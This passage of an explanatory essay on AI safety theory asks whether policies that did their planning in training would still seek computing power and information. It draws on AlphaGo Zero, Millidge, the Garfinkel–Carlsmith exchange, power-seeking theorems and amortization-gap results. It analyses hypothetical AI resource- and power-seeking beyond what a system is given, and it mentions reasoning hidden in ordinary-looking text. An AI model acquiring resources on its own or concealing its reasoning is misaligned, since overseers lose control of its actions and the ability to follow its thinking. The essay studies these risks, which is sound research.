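# Whether Learned Policies That Plan During Training Still Need Computing Power and Information When They Act

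## Learned policies, search and the argument about resources

A computer program can choose an action by working out on the spot where its options lead, or by relying on what a training process worked out earlier and stored. Most neural networks rely on stored results. Engineers train them on many cases, and they then handle each new case quickly. The difference matters for a long-standing argument in AI safety that capable AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to gather computing power and information. That argument assumes a system that plans while it acts. Whether it also applies to a system that did most of its planning in training depends on what that system could do with more computing power.

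### One network, two ways to choose a move

The board game Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at a turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, relies on a neural network that takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, so the network's move probabilities are a policy. One run of an input through the network's layers is called a *forward pass*. The network's design fixes the amount of computation in a forward pass, so an obvious position takes as much computation as a baffling one.

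This network can play Go with the least computation by running one forward pass and taking the move with the highest probability. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a player that did this. The full program adds a *search*, meaning that it generates several possible plans at run time, evaluates them and chooses the best it has found. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one simulated line of play at a time.

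1. From the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move with the highest score Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N). Here Q is the average value found below that move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the earlier visits to it, "total visits" counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried.
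2. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position and runs one forward pass on it, which yields new move probabilities and a value.
3. The program carries that value back along the line of play and updates the average Q of every move on it.
4. After a set number of simulations, the program picks a move, and the moves that it visited most often are the likeliest choices.

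In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation needs about one forward pass, so a search of that size uses over a thousand times as much computation as choosing a move with the network alone. In the developers' own tournament, the network played much better with search, by more than 2,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Researchers call computing power "compute". The compute a trained system uses on a particular problem is called *test-time compute*, or inference compute.

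AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. Over about three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, searching at every move. The training procedure adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part shrinks as the network's value estimate v approaches the game's result z, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's probabilities π. The improved network then guided the next round of searches, which gave it better moves to imitate.

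*Distillation* is training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. Here, the slower system was the network's own search. After training, a single forward pass could approximate some of what had earlier taken 1,600 simulations. This is *amortized planning*, in which the developer does the heavy computation for planning once, during training, and each later decision needs little computation.

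### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by Beren Millidge (2022) from his work at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the difference in general terms. A direct optimizer solves each new problem from scratch by comparing candidate solutions against some measure of success. Tree search is the standard example. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from problems to solutions, using a large set of solved problems, and it solves a new problem by evaluating that function.

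A reader's comment under Millidge's essay offers a compact notation. Given a problem x, a direct optimizer outputs

g(x) = the y in A with the lowest loss L(y),

where L measures how bad an answer is and A is the set of answers that the system can examine. More compute means a larger A. An amortized optimizer outputs

g(x) = f(x; φ),

where φ stands for the network's parameters. Training chose φ beforehand, to make the average loss over many examples as low as possible. Once φ is fixed, nothing in the formula grows with the compute available at run time.

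The two approaches also use resources at different times. A direct optimizer uses compute for every decision, even when it has already solved a similar problem. An amortized optimizer needs substantial resources at the start to obtain solved examples, and very little after that. In Millidge's chess example, a tree search needs only the rules and a very large amount of compute, while a learned player would have to see millions of games.

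With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the best possible solution. An amortized optimizer instead reaches the Bayes-optimal posterior, which is the best possible estimate of the solution given the training data. If the training data contains no good enough solution, fitting the data more closely will not produce one. Millidge gives the example of a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem still open today. A perfect model of today's internet would produce the speculation that people today would write under that heading.

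Another commenter objected that developers can also use compute to generate training examples. A reinforcement learner with unlimited compute could gather unlimited experience, and its data would include whatever a direct optimizer would have found. AlphaGo Zero supports the objection, since its own searches supplied its training examples and their quality rose from round to round. Millidge's ceiling therefore holds for a given body of data, and a developer who can generate better data can raise it, though the compute for doing so is still used before the system acts.

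Most systems that use direct optimization combine it with learned components. Planning programs such as AlphaGo Zero almost always start from a learned policy that suggests promising moves, and they use a learned estimate of a position's value to avoid following every line of play to its end. In Millidge's account, people also combine the two, relying largely on habit in familiar tasks and planning deliberately when a task is new, hard and important to them.

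Language models are harder to classify. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, running a forward pass for each and reading its own earlier output as input. It can therefore write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and use them to produce its answer. Millidge regards this as a basic form of direct optimization. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to use a long chain of thought. Each of its forward passes uses a fixed amount of computation, but the number of passes can vary with the problem.

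Developers can also shift work between training and use. If they have a second model that scores answers, they can let the language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which takes extra compute every time. Or they can train the language model on the scores until its first answer is usually good.

### Why a planner would want resources

The argument that planning systems would gather resources has three steps.

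1. A system that plans does better by the standard of its own goal when it has more compute, because it can examine more plans and follow them further, and when it has more information, because it can judge those plans more accurately.
2. This is true for a wide range of goals.
3. Planners with many different goals therefore have reason to acquire compute and information.

Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, using a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2013) later explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it would form subgoals of getting more of both. A goal that concerns only chess would give it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. Such systems would also seek information by trading,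 spying or using better sensors. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea and named it *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful, including resources. How much the thesis can support is disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges its use in arguments that advanced AI would seek power.

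The argument concludes that a system has a reason to get resources, but that reason may never affect what the system does. It matters only if the system can consider plans for getting resources and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, disputes this part of the argument. It accepts that talking about a program's goals can be useful, but denies that algorithms built for a specific problem could be dangerous in the way Omohundro suggests. An ordinary chess program searches only chess moves, and no sequence of those will get it a faster processor. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, can plan over the world outside the game.

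A less ambitious system would not necessarily avoid the conclusion. A *satisficer* is an agent that stops searching once it finds a plan that meets a set standard, rather than looking for the best one. This limits how much compute it can use on any one problem, but the limit may be high. Finding even one acceptable plan can take a long search if the standard is strict or acceptable plans are rare, and until it finds one, a satisficer gains from more compute just as a maximizer does. A standard that includes confidence raises the demand further. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and observed that if it maximizes its chance of success, it can always use more resources to check its count again. A satisficer that needs to be 99% sure would stop checking at 99%, but it might need better instruments to get there. The stopping rule also doesn't favour modest plans,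 so if the first acceptable plan a satisficer finds involves renting a data centre, it will accept that plan.

The proposed escape drops the search altogether. A policy that maps situations straight to actions examines no alternatives at run time, so there is no set A to enlarge and nothing to use extra compute for. Step 1 would then fail for compute, whatever the policy's goal. The escape is more limited for information, because a policy's output depends on its input. For example, a card player with a fixed policy may still win more often if it can see another player's hand.

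### Three meanings of "pressure"

Writers who speak of a "pressure" towards more compute or information may have any of three claims in mind.

*Return to compute* is how much a system's results improve when it has more test-time compute. An experimenter can measure it by changing the amount of compute.

*Training pressure* is the tendency of training to reinforce behaviour that uses more compute or information because that behaviour earns more reward. Developers can produce a similar effect themselves when they see that longer computation gives better results and decide to pay for it.

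*Resource-seeking* is action by the system itself to get compute, time or information beyond what it was given.

A policy can perform better with more computing power without being trained to seek it. Search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger, but Silver and colleagues set the number of simulations. The network had no output that could extend the search, and the training loss did not reward longer searches.

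Training that pushes a model to use more of a resource does not necessarily make it seek more than it is given, either. Suppose a reasoning model is rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, and longer chains of thought lead to correct answers more often. Training will then tend to lengthen its chains of thought. The model may come to use all 30,000 tokens that its developers allow for each problem without ever trying to obtain more.

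According to the resource argument, a system has a reason to seek resources because more compute improves its results. This follows only if a planner notices the improvement and can act on it. Resource-seeking can also arise without this reasoning. A policy trained to imitate engineers who request more servers whenever a job runs slowly would make the same requests, even when more servers do not help.

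Different parts of this question call for different kinds of evidence. Philosophers can check whether the steps of the argument follow and find cases that a general claim misses, but they cannot show by argument how common those cases are. Mathematicians can prove, for a precisely defined class of problems, how much of the work can be done in training and how much has to wait until the problem arrives. Board games give the cleanest measurements of how much compute improves play, because experimenters can vary training and search separately and count wins. They are poor evidence about resource-seeking, however, because no legal move obtains more compute.

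Inspecting a trained network can reveal whether something like a search takes place inside its layers. If it does, the simple form of the escape does not apply to that network. Tests of reasoning models provide evidence about how much extra compute improves results and, where researchers track the length of the chain of thought during training, about whether training pushes models to use more of it. Cost records show how much compute developers and customers choose to pay for, but spending can rise without the model doing anything to raise it. Direct evidence on resource-seeking has to come from agents with tools, such as language models that can run commands or search the web. Even then, observers have to distinguish an agent that sought more than it was given from one that used what its task required.

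## The argument over whether a policy without search has any use for more compute

The proposed escape from the resource argument claims that a policy without search cannot use extra compute and therefore has no reason to get any. Ben Garfinkel and Joe Carlsmith argued over whether such a policy could use extra compute while discussing Carlsmith's report on whether advanced AI systems would seek power over people. Garfinkel was one of the outside readers the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked to review a draft. Carlsmith published the reviews in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and the exchange followed in the comments under the post.

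### Two senses of planning

Carlsmith's report is about systems that use a model of the world to make plans and then act on those plans. In his reply to Garfinkel's review, he supposed that a feedforward network, in which information passes once from the first layer to the last, could do whatever people do when they plan a trip or work out how to cut down a tree. Garfinkel disagreed and used AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, to explain why. With tree search, the program simulates moves before choosing one. He saw no sense in which the network alone does this, although a well-trained one might still play as well as a person. Giving the network more time on a move does not improve its answer.

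Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, replied that the network might already be running simulations inside its layers. He expected that it eventually would if developers kept enlarging it and training it for longer, because the simplest circuit that scored highly would be one that simulated play. Garfinkel doubted this. Planning tends to take many steps in sequence, and the number of layers limits how many steps fit into a forward pass. He thought eight layers could not hold any meaningful amount of planning. He accepted that a network with a huge number of layers might plan in a loose sense, but he wasn't sure that training would produce one that did.

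Another comment supported Garfinkel by pointing out that people deliberate for seconds or minutes at roughly 100 sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought takes about 1,000 steps. But eight layers is low even for Go, since the larger version of AlphaGo Zero's network had about 80. Another commenter noted that a network can run the same layers several times, and that a fairly small search already gives much of the benefit of a large one. The limited depth that Garfinkel cites therefore restricts how long an internal simulation can be, but does not rule one out.

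Carlsmith then separated two senses of planning. In his own sense, a system plans if it runs something like simulations and its output depends on them in the right way. He took Garfinkel to require that the simulations also leave the agent with a different and better policy. Carlsmith's test for this stricter sense was to give an agent a problem, let it simulate and answer, and give it the same problem again. The agent plans in Garfinkel's sense if the first round of simulations can improve the second answer. Carlsmith thought a feedforward network could in principle plan in his own sense, though a shallow one could not plan much.

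Carlsmith's stricter sense differs slightly from what Garfinkel described. Garfinkel's planner improves its decision without further learning by thinking longer about the same move, as AlphaGo can with tree search. But if AlphaGo starts every search afresh, it will play no better when the same position comes up again, so it would fail Carlsmith's test even though it is Garfinkel's example of a planner.

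Garfinkel's description is closer to adjustable thinking time, a property that Carlsmith discussed separately. Carlsmith agreed that a system is more worrying if someone can improve its performance by turning up one setting, such as search depth. But he considered this largely independent of both senses of planning. Only some systems that run simulations have such a setting. Even in a system that learns from its own planning, the relevant settings may be inside a network that nobody understands, where neither the developers nor the system can change them.

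Four possible Go players show how the properties can vary separately:

| Player | Runs simulations that affect its move | Plays better with more time on a move | Plays better when the position recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no internal simulation | No | No | No |
| Network that simulates inside its layers | Yes | No | No |
| Network with tree search, starting afresh each time | Yes | Yes | No |
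| The same player, retrained on its own searches | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the third column measures a return to test-time compute, but Carlsmith's concern about power depends only on the second. He thought the resource argument makes most sense for an agent whose simulations let it notice that power would help. He imagined developers who train several planning models, none of which seek power, and then train a new one that can run more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, the new model realizes that power would be useful and tries to get it. The example does not require the model to learn anything after training, or anyone to be able to lengthen its thinking.

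### Uses for compute outside the forward pass

Suppose that Garfinkel is right about the network without search. Extra compute then cannot improve the choice it is making now, but it may still be useful for something else. Consider a fixed policy that runs an online shop and can rent servers as one of its actions. More servers would not change its forward pass at all, but they would let the shop serve more customers. The gain from renting them is

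E[V(s, C + c)] − E[V(s, C)] − k,

where s is the situation, C is the compute that the policy already controls, c is the extra compute, k is its cost and V is the value of what follows. A fixed forward pass means that C has no effect on the present choice, but V can still depend on C.

Unlike a Go network whose only output is a move, a policy with a wider range of actions would have some that let it use compute to improve its later choices.

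A policy that can write notes and read them back can spread one problem over many forward passes, as a reasoning model does with its chain of thought. Some networks can do this without notes, by carrying an internal state from one step to the next. One such network, trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, solved more levels when experimenters gave it extra steps before its first move.

If the policy can run code, it can write a search program or call an existing one. A language model that plays chess poorly could start a chess engine and copy its moves, and the engine would play better on a faster machine.

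A policy that can train a successor has another use for compute, at the stage where amortized planning needs it most.

More information can help even a policy with none of these abilities. A contributor to the discussion under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* pointed out that planning far ahead is hard because small errors in predictions and actions quickly compound. Practical control systems therefore observe the result of each action and adjust. Where this is true, one new measurement may help more than another hour of planning, and a policy without search can use the measurement too.

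The second claim therefore fails for many systems that can act outside a narrow task. But a system that has a use for compute will not necessarily try to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. Goal Realization holds that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others for one of them. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

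Similarly, a policy might have a use for more servers but not take them because doing so would conflict with something else it had learned. It might also fail to connect the servers with their benefits. A planner can estimate the expected net gain from further thinking, which researchers call the value of computation, but a policy without search has such an estimate only if training gave it one. Thorstad adds that the amount matters. An agent that asks for one more server and an agent that takes over a data centre are both pursuing compute, but evidence that an agent would do the first does not show that it would do the second.

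### Whether amortized systems are safer

Millidge argues that amortized systems are likely to be much safer than direct optimizers. With enough compute, a tree-search planner can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before. An amortized system's behaviour in a new situation depends on how well its network generalizes from its training, and Millidge doubts that current networks can generalize arbitrarily far. If dangerous behaviour is rare among the solutions in its training data, using extra compute to fit that data more closely should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. He also expects sharply diminishing returns from more compute and data, which would make sudden jumps in ability less likely.

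Several readers disputed this. One objected that any behaviour can count as modelling a distribution, so calling a system amortized says little about whether it is benign. Another, who had pointed out that a reinforcement learner can use compute to gather more data, added that this data would include harmful solutions unless something restricted the learner's exploration. Removing them could be as hard as keeping a planner's search away from them. A third doubted that measurements on familiar data could predict how a system will generalize to unfamiliar situations, since nobody can list them all. Millidge's conclusion depends heavily on his condition about the data, which is easier to meet when a network imitates examples that people have checked than when developers reward it for results and let it discover how to get them.

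Millidge also doubts that current networks contain powerful internal search, because search usually needs repeated steps and branching, and a forward pass has a fixed length. This resembles Garfinkel's argument about layers, but Millidge presents it as a tentative judgement about current designs, which could change as networks grow. He notes that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, and may do so by running an iterative procedure internally. One reader thought he was too confident about what search requires, because the range of possible feedforward networks is very large. The reader also suggested that language models must do something close to search, since they imitate goal-directed people so well. Someone else replied that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour, so it would be impossible to tell from behaviour alone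 whether a network searches.

Millidge acknowledged that a language model could search across several forward passes, even if no single pass contains a search, because it reads its own earlier output. The search might not be visible in the text, since the model could encode extra information in ordinary-looking words. He thought this would probably be hard to develop in ordinary text prediction, but observed that people give models scratch-pads and external memory almost entirely to pass information to later computations.

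A reader added that people can also build the search outside the network, as they did with AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Both arrangements have since become common, as developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought and given language models tools. Millidge's case for safety is therefore strongest for a network that answers in one forward pass, but many of the most capable systems now work differently.

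### Resource-gathering as a habit

A policy could also gather resources without planning to. Carlsmith accepted that training could produce simple rules of behaviour that favour gaining power. He called such rules "sphexish", after *Sphex*, a genus of wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. He found this version less convincing than the argument about planners, and he pictured power-seeking AI systems as noticing that gaining power would help. But he also said he was surprised by how much a system seemed able to do with sphexish behaviour.

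OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned any directly for touching the objects. Both still learned to take control of blocks and ramps because doing so helped them win. During training, the agents tried many actions, and those that led to reward were reinforced. The resulting habits replaced the search that a planner would do at run time.

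A habit of this kind can continue after it stops being useful. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent planning to open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. This suggests that researchers can tell a habit from a plan by removing the benefit of a resource and checking whether the agent still collects it. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such examples, because the agents were very simple and broader training should make such gross errors less likely. His objection is weaker when gathering the resource remains useful, as it did in hide-and-seek, because the habit is then not an error by the standard of the reward.

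Training can also create habits of gathering information. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that play in animals is an amortized form of experiment. A young animal explores because evolution has given it a tendency to do so, without calculating what it might learn. A reply added that reinforcement learning systems often benefit from an extra reward for novelty, and that some dopamine neurons respond to approximate measures of information gained. A policy trained with such a reward could keep looking for new information without ever estimating its value.

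### Theorems about trained decision-makers

Examples can show that such habits are possible, and some researchers have tried to prove that they should be common. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares the actions open to an agent under many different assignments of reward. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single final state, or enter a room and choose between two other final states. There are six ways to distribute three different rewards among the three states. Entering the room is optimal in four of them, because the best reward is in one of the room's two states.

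Under the general theorem, one action tends to be optimal at least as often as another if the first leads to a region containing a relabelled copy of everything the second makes reachable, and no third action reaches either region. An optimal policy here is a rule that gives an action for each state. It could be a stored table, so the result does not depend on search. But the theorem applies only to optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal.

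Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped that assumption in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022). They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the reward, can redirect its choice. Suppose that swapping around the parts of any parameter setting that favours action A can produce one that favours action B. If no two A settings produce the same B setting, the procedure favours B under at least as many settings as A. If each A setting produces several B settings that no other A setting produces, the procedure favours B under several times as many.

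The procedure can be a training process. Suppose developers could reward any of a thousand outcomes, and training reliably produces a policy that reaches whichever one they choose. If 900 of the outcomes require the agent to leave the first room, training will produce a policy that leaves it in those 900 cases, without the policy having to compare plans. Likewise, if most of the outcomes required extra servers, training would produce a policy that gets them in most cases.

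The theorem is based on a count of possible rewards, but developers do not choose rewards at random. They might reward a coding model for finishing tasks within a fixed computing budget and penalize it for exceeding the budget. The theorem gives no probability that they will do this. It also requires that training can redirect the policy, which may not be true if the agent never discovers the room's exit.

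Thorstad illustrates the problem with counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most assignments of reward will favour entering it. Either developers could then make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states would be little help in predicting what the agent will do.

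Thorstad also questions the inference from what an agent would do under other possible rewards to what it will actually do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person who would rob her, but it gives no reason to think he could easily have become that person. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of bad possibilities without making him more likely to commit any of them. Thorstad directs his objections at the 2021 theorem and expects many of them to apply to later versions. This objection does apply to the 2022 result, which also relies on counting rearrangements. Predicting whether a trained policy will gather compute requires knowing which rewards developers use and what behaviour training on them produces.

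### Satisficers and maximizers

The 2022 theorem also covers some satisficers, including a procedure that chooses at random among all outcomes that meet a standard. A region with more outcomes tends to contain more acceptable ones, so this procedure is also more likely to enter it, even though it has no preference for the best outcome.

Stuart Armstrong had given a different reason for doubting that satisficers are safe in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He considered a satisficer whose standard is a level of expected utility and which is able to modify itself. Let U be the utility it cares about. Armstrong argued that

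E[U, if the agent becomes a maximizer of U] ≥ E[U, if it remains a satisficer],

because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. He made an exception for cases where others would punish the agent for being a maximizer. If the satisficer has an acceptable but complicated plan, it could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the work to that. When modifying itself is easy, this may be the simplest way to meet its standard.

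The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer can be an acceptable plan, but a satisficer has no reason to prefer it to other acceptable plans. Its choice depends on which acceptable plan it finds first and how hard each plan is to carry out. If Bostrom's paperclip-making agent has a working paperclip machine, it will probably find using the machine easier than redesigning itself. Armstrong's concern is more serious when the standard is hard to meet directly and handing the task to an optimizer is easy.

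A policy without search would not compare these plans, but it could learn to hand over work out of habit. Suppose someone asks a language model for a delivery schedule that is good enough. The model may have learned to answer such requests by calling an optimization program, because one line of code is easier to produce than a schedule worked out by hand. That program will search for the cheapest schedule and keep using compute until it proves that no cheaper one exists or reaches a time limit. The compute used then depends on the time limit, even though the person asked only for a satisfactory schedule and the model ran no search of its own.

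## What theory says can be worked out in advance

A delivery company can run an optimization program to search for each new schedule, or it can train a network on many days' orders so that one forward pass produces each schedule. For familiar problems, such training can nearly eliminate the need for further computation. But some problems seem to need more sequential steps than a forward pass contains, and training cannot supply facts that nobody knew when it ended.

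### The amortization gap

Let x describe a problem, such as one day's orders, and let f(y; x) measure how bad the answer y is for that problem. With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer would find

y*(x) = the y with the lowest f(y; x).

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets this beside the amortized objective. Training looks for one set of weights,

θ* = the θ with the lowest average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x) over problems x drawn from a distribution p(x),

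where ŷ_θ(x) is the network's answer. A policy fits the same form if x is the situation, y is the action and f is the expected value of the action with its sign reversed.

The *amortization gap* is the average difference in loss between the two:

G(θ) = average of [f(ŷ_θ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x)].

The gap cannot be negative, because y*(x) is the best possible answer. The second term does not depend on θ, so training that lowers the average loss narrows the gap by the same amount. The gap is also the most that extra computation at run time could gain on average, even with unlimited compute used perfectly.

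Amortization can save a lot of time. Amos compared a trained policy with a standard optimizer on a simulated humanoid robot, where 45 numbers describe the joints and each action consists of 17 torques. The policy chose actions for a batch of 1,000 situations in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than the optimizer working from scratch.

A toy problem shows why the gap can remain after training. Suppose the right answer to problem x is x², the loss is the squared error, and the training problems are x = 1 and x = 2. A network with a single weight θ answers θx. Its best weight is 1.8, which gives 1.8 instead of 1 and 3.6 instead of 4, for an average loss of 0.4. Further training cannot reduce this loss, because any change that improves one answer worsens the other by more. A network with two weights can learn the rule 3x − 2, which is right for both training problems. But if it is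 later given x = 3, it answers 7 instead of 9.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in models that learn to generate images. One part of such a model, the encoder, takes in an image and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden features that could have produced it. The researchers compared this output with the best distribution of the same form, which they found by running an optimizer on each image until the result stopped improving. They also measured a second gap, which arises because a simple distribution cannot match the true one exactly, however long the optimizer runs. Both gaps are in nats, a unit of log-probability:

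| Training images | Gap due to the form of the distribution | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | Not tested |

The amortization gap was by far the larger of the two on the photographs, which were the hardest images. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the training images but overfitted to them, so its outputs suited new images less well. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) describes the same conflict, in which an encoder with too little capacity cannot represent the best answers and one with too much generalizes badly. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests starting from the encoder's output and refining it for each data point at run time. This can recover some of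 the lost accuracy, but it requires some of the computation that amortization avoids.

According to Amos, amortization works best when the problems come from a narrow range and the solution changes smoothly from one to the next. It works badly when users need very accurate answers. Training by imitation can add further error, because it usually minimizes the distance between the network's answer and the expert's, and two answers at the same distance can have very different losses. Training a network may also take more computation than solving the problems directly. If training takes F units of computation and a direct solution takes d units more than a forward pass, training saves computation overall only after F/d problems.

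Closing the gap helps only if f accurately measures how good an action is. In reinforcement learning, another network usually estimates an action's value. Amos warns that a policy that optimizes an inaccurate estimate more thoroughly may do worse in the real system. Extra computation would then make performance worse, even though it shrank the gap as measured by the estimate.

Amos also suggests a safeguard for unfamiliar problems. In many applications, checking how good an answer is takes little compute, so a system can keep the network's answer when it passes the check and call a slower optimizer when it fails. Such a system is a satisficer that mostly acts without search, and the compute it needs depends on how often the network's answer fails.

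### When further thinking is worth its cost

A fixed standard does not account for the benefit of further thinking or the resources it would use. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this trade-off in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, an agent that follows the theory keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and acts when none does.

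Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, studied an agent that has to choose among several actions and can run simulations to estimate how useful each would be. Every simulation costs c. When the agent stops, it takes the action with the highest estimate. If N is the number of simulations it runs under the best possible stopping rule, then

E[N] ≤ (E[highest true utility] − highest current estimate) / c.

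The numerator is the agent's average gain from learning the true utility of every action. Suppose its best action has an estimated utility of 0.70 and perfect knowledge would raise the expected result to 0.80. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, the agent should run at most 10 on average. If training raises the first estimate to 0.78 and leaves the 0.80 unchanged, the limit falls to 2. If cheaper computing then cuts the loss per simulation to 0.001, the limit rises to 20.

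This limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which favourable and unfavourable simulations can keep cancelling out, so an agent with the best stopping rule occasionally deliberates for a very long time. They also show that an agent that considers only its next simulation tends to stop too early, because a single result may be unable to change the decision when several together could.

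As an illustration of how training changes the demand for thinking, suppose that a system's chance of success after t units of thought is

0.95 − 0.25 · 2^(−t).

The chance starts at 0.70, and each unit of thought halves the remaining distance to 0.95. A satisficer stops when the chance reaches its standard. An agent that loses 0.01 per unit of thought stops when a little more thought would gain less than it loses. Suppose better training cuts the initial distance from 0.25 to 0.05, so that the chance starts at 0.90.

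| Agent | Units of thought before the better training | Units of thought after it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a standard of 0.90 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Satisficer with a standard of 0.94 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Agent that pays 0.01 per unit | 4.1 | 1.8 |

If A is the number that training reduces, a satisficer with standard s stops at t = log₂(A / (0.95 − s)). An agent that stops when the marginal gain from thinking falls to p, the value of the resources each unit of thought uses, does so at t = log₂(0.693A / p), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A fivefold cut in A therefore saves each of them about 2.3 units. Training reduces the thinking needed in every row, but eliminates it only for the satisficer whose standard the first answer already meets. The second agent would do no thinking only if A fell below about 0.014. If p also fell fivefold, this agent would go back to 4.1 units, and the better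 training would not reduce its thinking at all. A satisficer with a standard of 0.96 would never reach it, even after the better training, and would think until something else stopped it.

Training can also make thinking more productive. Suppose the system still starts at 0.70 but can now approach 0.99. The satisficer with a standard of 0.90 then needs only 1.7 units of compute instead of 2.3, while the agent that weighs further gains against the compute they require rises from 4.1 units to 4.3, because there is more to gain. The same improvement can therefore reduce one agent's demand for compute and increase another's. These figures depend on the assumed curve, but researchers have measured the trade-off between training and search in board games.

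An agent can learn when to stop computing instead of calculating the value of computation each time. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) gave a tree-search agent an extra action that ends the search, and trained it with a small penalty for each step. The agent's task was to choose the most valuable set of items from nine without exceeding a knapsack's weight limit. Its search length was 7.9 steps with a penalty of 0.0001 per step, and 3.0 steps with a penalty of 0.002. At the higher penalty, it scored 0.933 after subtracting the step penalties, compared with 0.900 for the best agent with a fixed search length, which used 9 steps.

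The learned rule was not always better. In a version with a bonus for finding the best possible selection, a penalty of 0.008 led the agent to cut its search to 3.8 steps, and it earned much less reward than an agent that always searched for 9 steps. Still, the network that decided whether to continue used a small, fixed amount of computation for each decision, without any search of its own, and it used reward to learn when searching was worthwhile.

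Researchers have applied the same idea to reasoning models. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a separate controller reads a language model's internal activations at possible stopping points and decides whether to ask for an answer. The utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for every token. With a penalty of 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worth using only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Reasoning models do not necessarily make this comparison well on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that when they divide a shared token budget among questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

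### Problems that need steps in sequence

In the illustration, better training could always improve the first answer. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives reason to doubt that this is true of every problem.

Most language models are transformers, which process all input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits that may become wider as the input grows but keep a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. Because developers can train such large models only by running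 the work in parallel, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any design that scales up this way will have similar limits.

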